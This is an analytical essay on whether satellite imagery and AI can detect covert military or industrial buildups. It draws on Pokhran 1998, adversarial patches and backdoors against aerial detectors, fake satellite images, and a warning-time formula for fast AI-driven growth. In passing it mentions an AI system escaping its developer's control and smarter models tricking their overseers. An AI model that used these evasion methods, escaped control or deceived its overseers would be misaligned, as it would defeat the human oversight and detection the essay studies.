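Satellites recorded some of the preparations. Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998), which summarizes US press reports, says an image from May 8 showed bulldozers near the site. A satellite took much clearer pictures around midnight Washington time on the night of May 10, about six hours before the first tests.

Accounts differ on what happened next. Rediff reports that an analyst saw a photograph of fences coming down shortly after 3 a.m. and raised the alarm, but experienced officers didn't arrive to review it for nearly five hours. CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?*, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that none of the analysts responsible for monitoring India's nuclear program were on duty and that they saw the pictures only after the tests.

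Jeremiah said that only one analyst regularly worked on the problem. For his review, he assigned ten analysts to it for about five days, and they began to piece together signs that a test might be coming. One person would have needed ten weeks for the same work, and would not have known, as the review team did, that the tests had taken place. Jeremiah also said that a lot of imagery lay "on the cutting room floor" because nobody had looked at it.

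Automated alerts could remove most of this delay. Software can check every image of a known test site within minutes at any hour, so an alert at midnight could have given officials about six hours of warning. An alert about the bulldozers on May 8 would have given them three days. But Jeremiah pointed out that similar activity had gone on at Pokhran since the early 1990s. A program that flagged every bulldozer would have raised many alarms before 1998, and officers might have learned to ignore them. Software could have helped more by comparing the whole pattern of bulldozers, missing fences and new cables with the images from 1995, but India had studied those images too and was trying to avoid repeating the pattern.

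An earlier alert might not have changed the outcome. When a reporter asked whether good intelligence could have prevented the tests, Jeremiah said that in his personal opinion it could not.

### A settled belief that India would not test

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which took power in India in March 1998, had practically announced its plans by promising in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons." On April 2, Pakistan's prime minister warned President Bill Clinton that India was taking a major step toward a working nuclear arsenal. Yet according to *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006), a CIA paper of April 13 suggested that no change in India's nuclear policy was imminent.

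Jeremiah blamed a mindset in which American officials expected the BJP to "behave as we behave." They assumed that politicians often drop campaign promises once in office and that India wouldn't risk the economic cost of a test. They had good reasons to think so. In *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, an analysis for Congress, Best (1998) notes that all of India's major parties wanted to keep the nuclear option and that the new prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had a reputation as a moderate. Indian officials also gave reassurances in about 20 high-level meetings. Some of these officials may have been sincere, because even senior cabinet ministers did not know about the plan. Jeremiah also remarked that Pakistan had been warning of an Indian test since about 1974.

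India had gone 24 years without a nuclear test, so a forecaster using only that record might have put the chance of one in any given month at about 0.3 percent. Even if the BJP's victory made a test ten times as likely, the monthly chance would have been only about 3 percent.

The belief that a test was unlikely also led officials to give India a low priority, so there were fewer pictures and too few people to examine them. Similarly, before India's first test in 1974, US intelligence had "no sense of urgency" about whether India would test, according to a review published by the National Security Archive (2011). Software could reduce this problem by checking every known test site all the time, even in countries where officials think a test is unlikely.

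The belief could still affect how officers respond to an alert. Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts and people who would argue against the prevailing view. A language model could write the best case for an imminent test every week at almost no cost, but it might also learn the prevailing view from the reports it is given. Some CIA analysts told Jeremiah's team that they had already considered other possibilities and still reached the usual conclusion.

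### The disputed decoy at Chandipur

India may also have drawn US satellites away from Pokhran. Clark writes that it moved extra equipment to Chandipur, a missile range on the east coast, to make preparations for a short-range missile test look like those for a much more important one. In his account, the satellites then concentrated on Chandipur and took few or no pictures of Pokhran.

Jeremiah said he "wouldn't give too much credence" to this story. He is probably a better source than Clark, because he had access to the classified record and Clark relies on press reports. Reports of pictures taken on May 8 and just before the tests also show that the satellites had not stopped covering Pokhran.

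Decoys of this kind should be less effective today, because a large satellite constellation can watch both places. But they could still use up analysts' time. If a builder sets up nine fake missile sites for each real one and the software can't tell them apart, analysts will have to investigate ten sites to find one.

### Patterns that fool object detectors

A builder can also try to deceive the software directly. Since the 2010s, researchers have shown that certain printed patterns, called "adversarial patches", can make a neural network miss an object that a person sees easily. The patches can greatly reduce detection accuracy when researchers add them to images by computer. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports that patches reduced aerial detectors' average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, by up to 88 percent.

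Outdoor results have been much weaker. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, filmed a Jeep in the California desert from a drone, mostly from about 120 meters up. They tested printed patches against four versions of a common object detector and found the patches "entirely ineffective." Bright sun, dust and trees changed how the patches looked in the footage. The researchers caution that they tested only a small part of the possible range of patches and conditions.

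Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had more success in images taken from 40 to 60 meters up. Their printed patches reduced the detector's confidence that a car was present to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level. Patches around the car reduced confidence most in simulation, but patches on the roof generally worked better outdoors. Conditions also favored the attack, because the detector was a 2018 design and the researchers knew every detail of it.

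Some of this effect comes from simply covering part of the car. In Woo and Lee's simulations, the detector's accuracy score fell from 56 percent to 6 percent with a designed pattern on the roof, and to 20 percent with a random one. The drop with the random pattern was almost three-quarters as large. The design mattered more for the detector's confidence, which fell by 73 percent with the designed pattern and by 29 percent with the random one. The outdoor test compared covered cars with bare ones, so it can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering the car.

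In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) controlled for this by comparing each simulated decal with another of the same size. The design raised the failure rate of the four object detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points. When they printed decals and photographed them outdoors, they detected no effect, but the test was small and could rule out only a success rate above 13.3 percent. The simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, so the decals may still have worked as predicted.

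All three outdoor tests used vehicles seen from low altitude, and satellite images are much coarser. Woo and Lee's roof sheet measured about 1.2 by 0.8 meters. At the 34-centimeter resolution of a WorldView Legion satellite, it would cover about 4 by 2 pixels, too few to preserve a detailed pattern. In Planet's daily images, it would be smaller than one pixel. A factory roof is big enough to carry a visible pattern, but results for cars are weak evidence of whether such a pattern would work on a roof.

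*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), reached a similar conclusion about military use. It found that many attacks meant to hide objects would be impractical because the attacker would need to know too much about the defender's system. It suggested ordinary concealment as an alternative. A tarpaulin hides a truck from both software and people, whereas a strange printed pattern may draw a person's attention.

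### Corrupted training data and generated images

An attacker who can't deceive a finished detector might corrupt its training data instead. This can give the model a "backdoor," a hidden flaw that makes it fail when a certain mark appears. The model may work normally otherwise, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the flaw. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), a survey of threats to satellite image analysis, cites several studies of backdoors in models trained on such images, including work on detecting and defending against them.

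This research shows that backdoors can work in the laboratory, but there is no publicly known case of a builder using one to hide a site from an intelligence agency. The builder would need access to the agency's training images or labels. Projects as large as NGA's $700 million labeling effort involve many workers, which creates opportunities for tampering. Someone who gained that access might have easier options than planting a backdoor. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on its model.

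AI can also generate entire satellite images. A fake image of an empty field could hide a factory, and one of a missile base could cause a false alarm. In *Deepfake Geography*, Yerzhanuly (2025) trained models to distinguish real satellite images from generated ones, using more than 130,000 examples. The best model was right 95 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for an older type of network. The study covered only visible-light images, not radar.

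If fakes are rare, most images that detection software flags will be real. With 10 fakes among 10,000 images, software that is right 95 percent of the time would flag about 500 real ones. New image generators could lower its accuracy until researchers retrain it.

The most reliable way to check an image is to compare it with one from a different source, as *The Washington Post* did with Iran's published images in 2026. An agency that receives images directly from its own satellites is much less likely to be fooled by a fake image than a journalist who finds one on social media. To deceive the agency, a builder would have to break into its systems and alter every new image of the site, including those from other operators.

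### Radar interference around Sevastopol

Radar satellites measure faint echoes from the ground, so a powerful transmitter on a similar frequency can cover part of an image with bright streaks. In November 2023, two articles cited by He reported electromagnetic interference over Crimea, including around Sevastopol, the home port of Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

The interference could make ships and vehicles harder to see in those radar images, but it also showed analysts roughly where to look. *Naval News* headlined its article "Russia's powerful invisible defenses around Sevastopol rendered visible." Interference can reveal a location whether it comes from deliberate jamming or from the normal operation of air defense radars. Optical satellites can still photograph the area in clear weather. Russia loses little by attracting attention to a naval base that everyone already knows about, but a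 builder who jammed radar satellites over an unknown valley would draw analysts to the site.

### The cost of hiding

Concealment takes time and labor that could otherwise go into building. Chand writes that the engineers at Pokhran worked around the clock for almost two months to keep up a normal routine while preparing the tests. If half of a builder's effort went into hiding, a one-year project would take two years, giving the defender an extra year to find it. The extra work at Pokhran was acceptable because the job was small and India needed to hide it only until the tests.

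A builder must also hide from several sensors at once. A disguise with a 70 percent chance of working against each of three sensors has only a 34 percent chance of working against all three, if the chances are independent. India still avoided detection by optical satellites, radar satellites and informants, partly by working between satellite passes, which is effective against any satellite with a predictable orbit. Researchers are also testing attacks on more than one sensor. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack on detectors that combine visible and infrared images.

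Some disguises attract attention. The shelters over China's missile silos at Yumen hid the work inside, but they also helped researchers find the field. Syria avoided this mistake at Al Kibar by leaving out fences and air defenses. The best disguise therefore looks ordinary, like a warehouse, and that limits what a builder can put inside.

### What a builder could learn about the software

India hid its test preparations partly because it knew what American analysts looked for. A future builder might learn what detection software looks for. Kitware published the settings for GeoWATCH, which show that its first stage discards areas smaller than 7,200 square meters. A builder could divide a project among scattered sites below that size. An agency can keep its own settings secret and change them, but a builder may not need to know them exactly. *ColorFD* (2026) presents a physical attack on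 satellite and aerial image detectors that doesn't require access to their inner workings.

The greater danger is that a detector can fail in the same way everywhere, just as analysts who rely on one language model can share its mistakes. Even if a detector finds 90 percent of plants on average, a builder who discovers one disguise that always works against it can use it on every plant.

Using several detectors helps only if they have different weaknesses, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the 2022 benchmark, patches reduced precision by up to 85 percent on detectors whose details the attacker didn't know, almost as much as on a known one. Shrestha and colleagues, however, found that their decals had almost no effect on most of the detectors they weren't designed for. Part of the difference may be that the benchmark reports the largest reductions observed, while Shrestha and colleagues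 subtracted the effect of covering the vehicle.

A simple protection is to have people check some of the places that the software has dismissed. Suppose analysts check a random 1 percent of those places each month. A builder can't avoid these checks by studying the software. Within a year, the analysts would have an 11 percent chance of checking a single hidden plant, or a 70 percent chance of checking at least one if there were ten. They would still have to recognize the plant, which might look like a warehouse.

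## Can faster detection keep up with a faster builder?

Israel identified Syria's reactor late but still destroyed it in time because Syria took about six years to build it. AI could make a future buildup much faster by planning construction, running robots and designing better factories. Defenders would then have to detect a buildup sooner after it starts just to keep the warning time they have now.

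### A formula for warning time

Let *d* be the number of days a buildup takes to double in size. It first becomes visible at size *S* and becomes decisive at size *D*, so it needs log<sub>2</sub>(*D*/*S*) doublings to get from one to the other. If *L* is the detection delay in days, the warning time is

*W* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*D*/*S*) − *L*.

Size can be anything that matters to the outcome, such as the number of drones a group of factories can make each month. If satellites can first see the factories when they make 100 drones a month, and 100,000 a month would be decisive, *D*/*S* is 1,000, or about ten doublings.

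Suppose the detection delay is 180 days, and analysts spend 90 of those on a step that AI could finish in one. Automating that step reduces the delay to 91 days.

| Doubling time | Time from visible to decisive | Warning with a 180-day delay | Warning with a 91-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 10 years | 9.5 years | 9.7 years |
| 30 days | 299 days | 119 days | 208 days |
| 10 days | 100 days | 80 days too late | 9 days |

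AI saves 89 days in every row. The defender has more than nine years of warning, with or without AI, against a builder whose force doubles every year. If the force doubles every 30 days, AI increases the warning by three-quarters. If it doubles every ten days, the defender learns of the buildup nine days before it becomes decisive instead of 80 days after. Nine days is enough to put forces on alert or carry out an already planned strike, but not to negotiate or build a matching force.

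The warning time reaches zero when the doubling time *d* equals *L*/log<sub>2</sub>(*D*/*S*), which is 18 days with the longer delay and 9 days with the shorter one. Automation therefore lets this defender keep up with a builder that grows about twice as fast.

### The ceiling on what AI can save

If AI can automate a share *p* of the delay, the rest, (1 − *p*) × *L*, remains even when the automated part takes no time at all. Detection therefore can't become more than

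1/(1 − *p*)

times faster. Computer scientists know the same relationship as Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program. In the example *p* is one-half, so the ceiling is 2, and doing the analysis in a second instead of a day would make almost no difference. If AI could automate 90 percent of the delay, the ceiling would be 10.

At Al Kibar, software that spotted the building on the first day would have made detection about five times faster, but analysts would still have needed about 15 months to learn what it was. A buildup that doubled every 30 days would have become decisive five months before they finished.

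A defender can also try to see the buildup when it is smaller. Halving *S* adds one doubling to the time available:

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(2*D*/*S*) = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*D*/*S*) + *d*.

Detecting a project at half the size gains the defender one doubling time, *d*, which is a year against the slowest builder in the table and ten days against the fastest. To match the 89 days that automation saves, the defender would have to detect the slowest builder's project at a size 16 percent smaller than before, and the fastest builder's at about one 480th of the previous size. Sharper sensors and better searches are therefore worthwhile against slow builders, but shortening the delay matters more against fast ones.

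If the builder and the defender both become ten times faster, the warning time falls to a tenth. For example, cutting the builder's doubling time from 30 days to 3 and the defender's delay from 180 days to 18 would cut the warning from 119 days to 12. The defender would still detect the buildup in time, but its officials would also have to decide ten times faster. The defender could match a tenfold speedup only if AI could automate at least 90 percent of its delay.

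### How fast could industry double?

The fastest recorded doublings of industrial output happened during wars. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) collected cases in which sudden demand forced factories to expand. US production of synthetic rubber grew 4.65-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every five and a half months. Denain and Rivière estimate that a similar shock today would make output double every 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and every 10 to 16 months for robotic arms and drones. These estimates assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion.

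Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, have described an "industrial explosion" in which robots build factories that build more robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that if humanoid robots costing about $100,000 each could do useful work, and their owners reinvested all the income, that income would be enough to double the number of robots in about six months. This growth rate is a rough minimum, because investors could also add outside money.

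The paper then uses examples from biology to suggest a faster limit. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in less than 48 hours, and one species of bacteria can do so in under ten minutes. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of about a week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce on their own, and finally manufacturing places individual atoms. One reader of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggested breeding small biological robots as fast as fruit flies and merging them into larger ones that could build ordinary factories.

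Living things such as duckweed show that physics allows very fast reproduction, but duckweed grows in water that already contains its nutrients. Doubling an industrial economy also requires doubling its mines, smelters and power plants. Binder includes all of these when estimating that a fully automated economy could double about once a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, though it stays under two years. Switching from fossil fuels to solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring it closer to two years than one. Binder assumes today's production methods, whereas Forethought's shortest estimates depend on technology that nobody has built.

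The table applies the formula to these estimates, again with *D*/*S* at 1,000 and a delay of 91 days.

| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, with construction delays | Whole economy | 1–2 years | 10–20 years |
| Denain and Rivière, after a demand shock | Output of four-legged robots | 5–8 months | 4–6 years |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Number of robots | 6 months | about 5 years |
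| Davidson and MacAskill | Physical economy with advanced technology | 1 week | 21 days too late |

In this example, automating the analysis gives the defender warning it would otherwise lack only for a fairly narrow range of doubling times, from 9 to 18 days. If the doubling time is a week, the defender gets no warning even with automated analysis. With known technology, it has years of warning even if its analysis is slow.

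Critics doubt both the speed and the likelihood of an industrial explosion. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from the technical series behind Binder's essay, one reader suggested that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck because chipmaking is complex and expands slowly. The reader still thought this was unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but had not studied the question in detail. Someone who posted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder to an online forum objected more broadly that the calculations show such growth is possible, but that we can learn "very little about its likelihood" from them.

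### Where the formula fails

The formula treats growth as smooth, but factories open all at once. According to Denain and Rivière, a new factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Construction is visible before production starts, which helps the defender, but a large state could start building every factory on the same day. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year, about 600 times the 2025 output, would take roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 construction workers. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. If every plant were built that quickly, a defender with a 180-day delay would understand the project 12 days after the plants opened. With a 91-day delay, it would have 77 days of warning before production began.

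Growth can also level off. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models a population of robots that help build more robots. In one outcome, they replace themselves faster than they wear out, but growth slows as their numbers rise and eventually stops. A buildup like that would become decisive later than its early doubling time suggests, or never.

A builder can split the work among many places. If each of *n* equal sites stays just below *S*, the size that a satellite search can pick out, the total can reach almost *n* × *S* before the defender sees anything. With 100 sites and a doubling time of 30 days, the defender loses almost 200 days of warning. The warning would then come 80 days too late with the long delay and 9 days too late with the short one, the same as against a single site that doubles every ten days. Small drones suit this approach. Ukraine's production began in small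 workshops rather than ordinary factories, and world output of such drones has passed 2 million a year. Dispersal also has drawbacks, since more sites mean more deliveries, more workers and more people who might talk.

Some routes to decisive power need so little industry that *S* has no useful meaning. According to Pimpale, a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological weapon needs a laboratory, but a cyberweapon needs only a computer. Pimpale also distinguishes weapons that work as public threats from those that work only while they stay secret. An attacker with a secret cyberweapon would have no reason to build anything a satellite could see.

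The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it keeps *L* constant as the buildup grows. Over 180 days, a project that doubled every ten days would grow by a factor of about 260,000. Long before that, its purpose would probably be obvious without careful analysis. If the defender recognized it at a tenth of its decisive size, it would have 33 days left. But recognition based on size alone comes late, and a government that had spent months debating the project when it was much smaller might need some of those 33 days to change its mind.

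### If defenders have comparable AI

The formula also treats *D* as fixed, as if the defender stood still. A defender with similar AI could expand its own industry, so the builder would have to reach a larger size to overpower it. If the builder doubles every *b* days and the defender every *c* days, the builder's size relative to the defender's doubles every

*bc*/(*c* − *b*) days.

If a builder doubled every 10 days and a defender every 15, the ratio of the builder's size to the defender's would double every 30 days. With a 180-day detection delay, the defender would have 119 days of warning, whereas a defender who wasn't growing would find out 80 days too late. If both doubled at the same rate, the ratio would stay constant.

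Defenders may well have AI about as capable as the builder's. Pimpale expects systems like today's to take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, so several projects could advance at once without any gaining a large lead. The defender's job is also easier in some ways, because it can check every new building in the images by copying a program onto more computers, while the builder has to do physical construction. The defender will need to check many more sites, because ordinary construction would boom as well. At the density in SMART's data, a country of 1 million square kilometers would have 20,000 new sites a year, and ten doublings would raise that to about 20 million.

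But growing at the same rate doesn't erase a head start. Binder calculates that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, and the ratio would stay at four to one as long as both sides grew equally fast. The calculation above also assumes that the defender is already expanding when the buildup begins, so it doesn't help a government that waits for a warning before building anything.

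Intelligence services also probably don't have the best AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, but some of the models' results are public, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by an unreleased version of Claude.

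The gap between internal and public models varies. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic used heavily for coding and other work but had no plan to release. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that between two of Anthropic's main models earlier in the year.

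Intelligence agencies mostly get their models from these companies, and the agencies inside the Pentagon have had to stop using Anthropic's. A government could ask a company to lend it an internal model in an emergency, which would help if the builder were a foreign state with weaker AI. If the builder were the company itself, or an AI system that had escaped its control, the government would probably have the weaker model.

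Suppose a better model let the builder double every 15 days instead of every 30, while the defender's older model still reduced its delay to 91 days. The warning time would fall from 208 days to 58. The defender would lose much less if image analysis were the only area where it was a generation behind, because an older model can compare two pictures well enough and a better one wouldn't shorten the wait for a satellite pass.

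The side with the best AI may not be the one that builds fastest. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to develop AI but win the race to industrial dominance. A defender with better models but fewer factories than the builder would be much better placed to detect a buildup than to match it.

### If physical limits slow the builder more than the watcher

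Even a well-planned buildup has to wait for concrete to set and power plants to be built. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the US economy in 71 sectors to estimate how quickly it could shift to rapid growth after full automation. In this model, energy production could not double within two years, even if the economy reinvested everything above current consumption. With realistic construction delays, the first doubling would take about four years and the second about half as long.

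A secret project would also grow more slowly, because it would have to start small. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a share of national output into a separate sector that runs without people. If that share is 13 percent, roughly what the United States now invests in all buildings and equipment, the economy doubles in about five years, compared with about twelve years at 0.1 percent. Even 0.1 percent of US output is about $30 billion a year, which would be fairly hard to hide from anyone who followed large purchases.

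A shortage of a single component can also delay a builder. Humanoid robots need high-precision reducers, gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that robot makers could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if they bought the world's entire supply of certain types of reducer. A builder in a hurry would have to expand the gear factories first, and analysts might spot the project in the manufacturers' order books before they saw any robots.

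Even if AI did everything else, the watcher would still have to wait for a satellite to pass overhead in clear weather. That wait would be much shorter than the time the builder needs to put up a single factory.

But limits on a whole economy don't always apply to a small part of it. In the same 71-sector model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States now makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. A state could give all the extra output to one weapons program without doubling its energy supply. Capacity can also double in less time than a new facility takes to build. If a mine takes three years to open, a builder that wants to double every year can start eight times as much mining capacity at once, as long as it can spare the machines.

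Physical limits therefore help the defender most in the first few years, when the builder still depends on today's factories and methods. That is also when a buildup is smallest and hardest to tell from ordinary investment. A defender that missed it then would have to detect it later, when the builder had better technology and shorter doubling times.

### If the builder plans better than the defender

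A much more capable planner could change every term in the formula in its favor, through choices the defender can't see in advance. It could shorten *d* with better factory designs, scatter the project so that it becomes visible only at a larger size, and lengthen *L* by giving every site an innocent explanation. It might also lower *D* by finding a weapon that needs fewer factories.

Such a planner could schedule the work of thousands of crews around the passes of hundreds of satellites, as India did on a small scale at Pokhran, and could test its disguises on copies of commercial detection software before breaking ground. One AI researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully." The researcher was talking about companies trying to control their own models, but analysts interpreting a building would have a similar problem.

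A builder may also be able to hide its power supply. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a well-funded builder might power a cluster of that size without the public grid. The sensors that governments use to find underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other tunnels.

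A fast builder also loses less time by hiding. If hiding halves the rate of growth, *d* doubles, which gives the defender an extra *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*D*/*S*) days. For a builder who would otherwise double every year, that is ten more years, and no disguise in the earlier cases lasted nearly that long. For one who would otherwise double every ten days, it is only 100 more days, so a disguise that delayed characterization by six months would easily be worth the slower growth.

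Even a superior planner can't fully control events. Suppliers make mistakes, workers talk and machines break. The planner also can't know everything the defender has collected, and one photograph like those from Vienna could undo years of careful work. This is a good reason to expect some secret projects to fail, but a weaker one to expect the defender to learn of them in time, because the Vienna photographs came about six years after construction began.

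### Watching rivals closely enough to deter them

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, using anything from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centers. Fear of sabotage should discourage states from trying. The paper argues that rivals can already observe each other well enough for this, because the largest data centers are visible from orbit and AI companies are fairly easy to spy on.

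The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold disputes this in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). His main objection is that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less hardware than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms, which satellites can't photograph.

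Arnold also argues that a breakthrough could come faster than rivals can collect and interpret evidence of it, and that development spread over many laboratories would strain any intelligence service. Spying could make matters worse, because an agent who monitors a rival's progress can also steal its secrets, and the rival can't be sure which the agent is doing. A state might use AI to spread false information that makes its program look less advanced.

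Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is close to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. An attack on the data centers could start a war over a threat that didn't exist. In another example, US agencies miss a new kind of model and China gains a decisive lead.

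In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. They reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections and regular talks would reduce the danger. They also think the hardware is hard to hide, because leading data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be built underground easily.

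Much of the disagreement is about speed. Hendrycks and Khoja would set the clearest limit at "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human help. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that has long warned about superintelligence, finds that an earlier proposal to enforce an AI treaty with air strikes also depends on speed. The proposal works only if others can detect and stop some level of progress before anyone builds AI smarter than humans.

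The warning-time formula supports part of each argument. Deterrence needs less warning than responding with an arms buildup, because a state can prepare a cyberattack in advance and use it within days. One or two weeks of warning could be enough, so if recursion took a year, detection could be fairly slow. But recursion might need no new construction. A company could begin it in an existing data center with chips it already owned, and satellite images would show nothing new. The defender would have to learn of it from a spy, an intercepted message or an employee.

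Some of these sources would still work if a builder spread its computing over many places. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblowers and records of each chip's successive owners could expose a project split among fairly small clusters. But chip records show only where the computing power is, and only people inside the project are likely to know that AI has taken over the research.

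If recursion turns out to be too fast to serve as a limit, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest agreeing on earlier limits with wider safety margins. That would give rivals more time, but ordinary projects would cross an earlier limit more often. A government with only days to decide would then have to choose between attacking a data center it didn't yet understand and using up its warning time to investigate.
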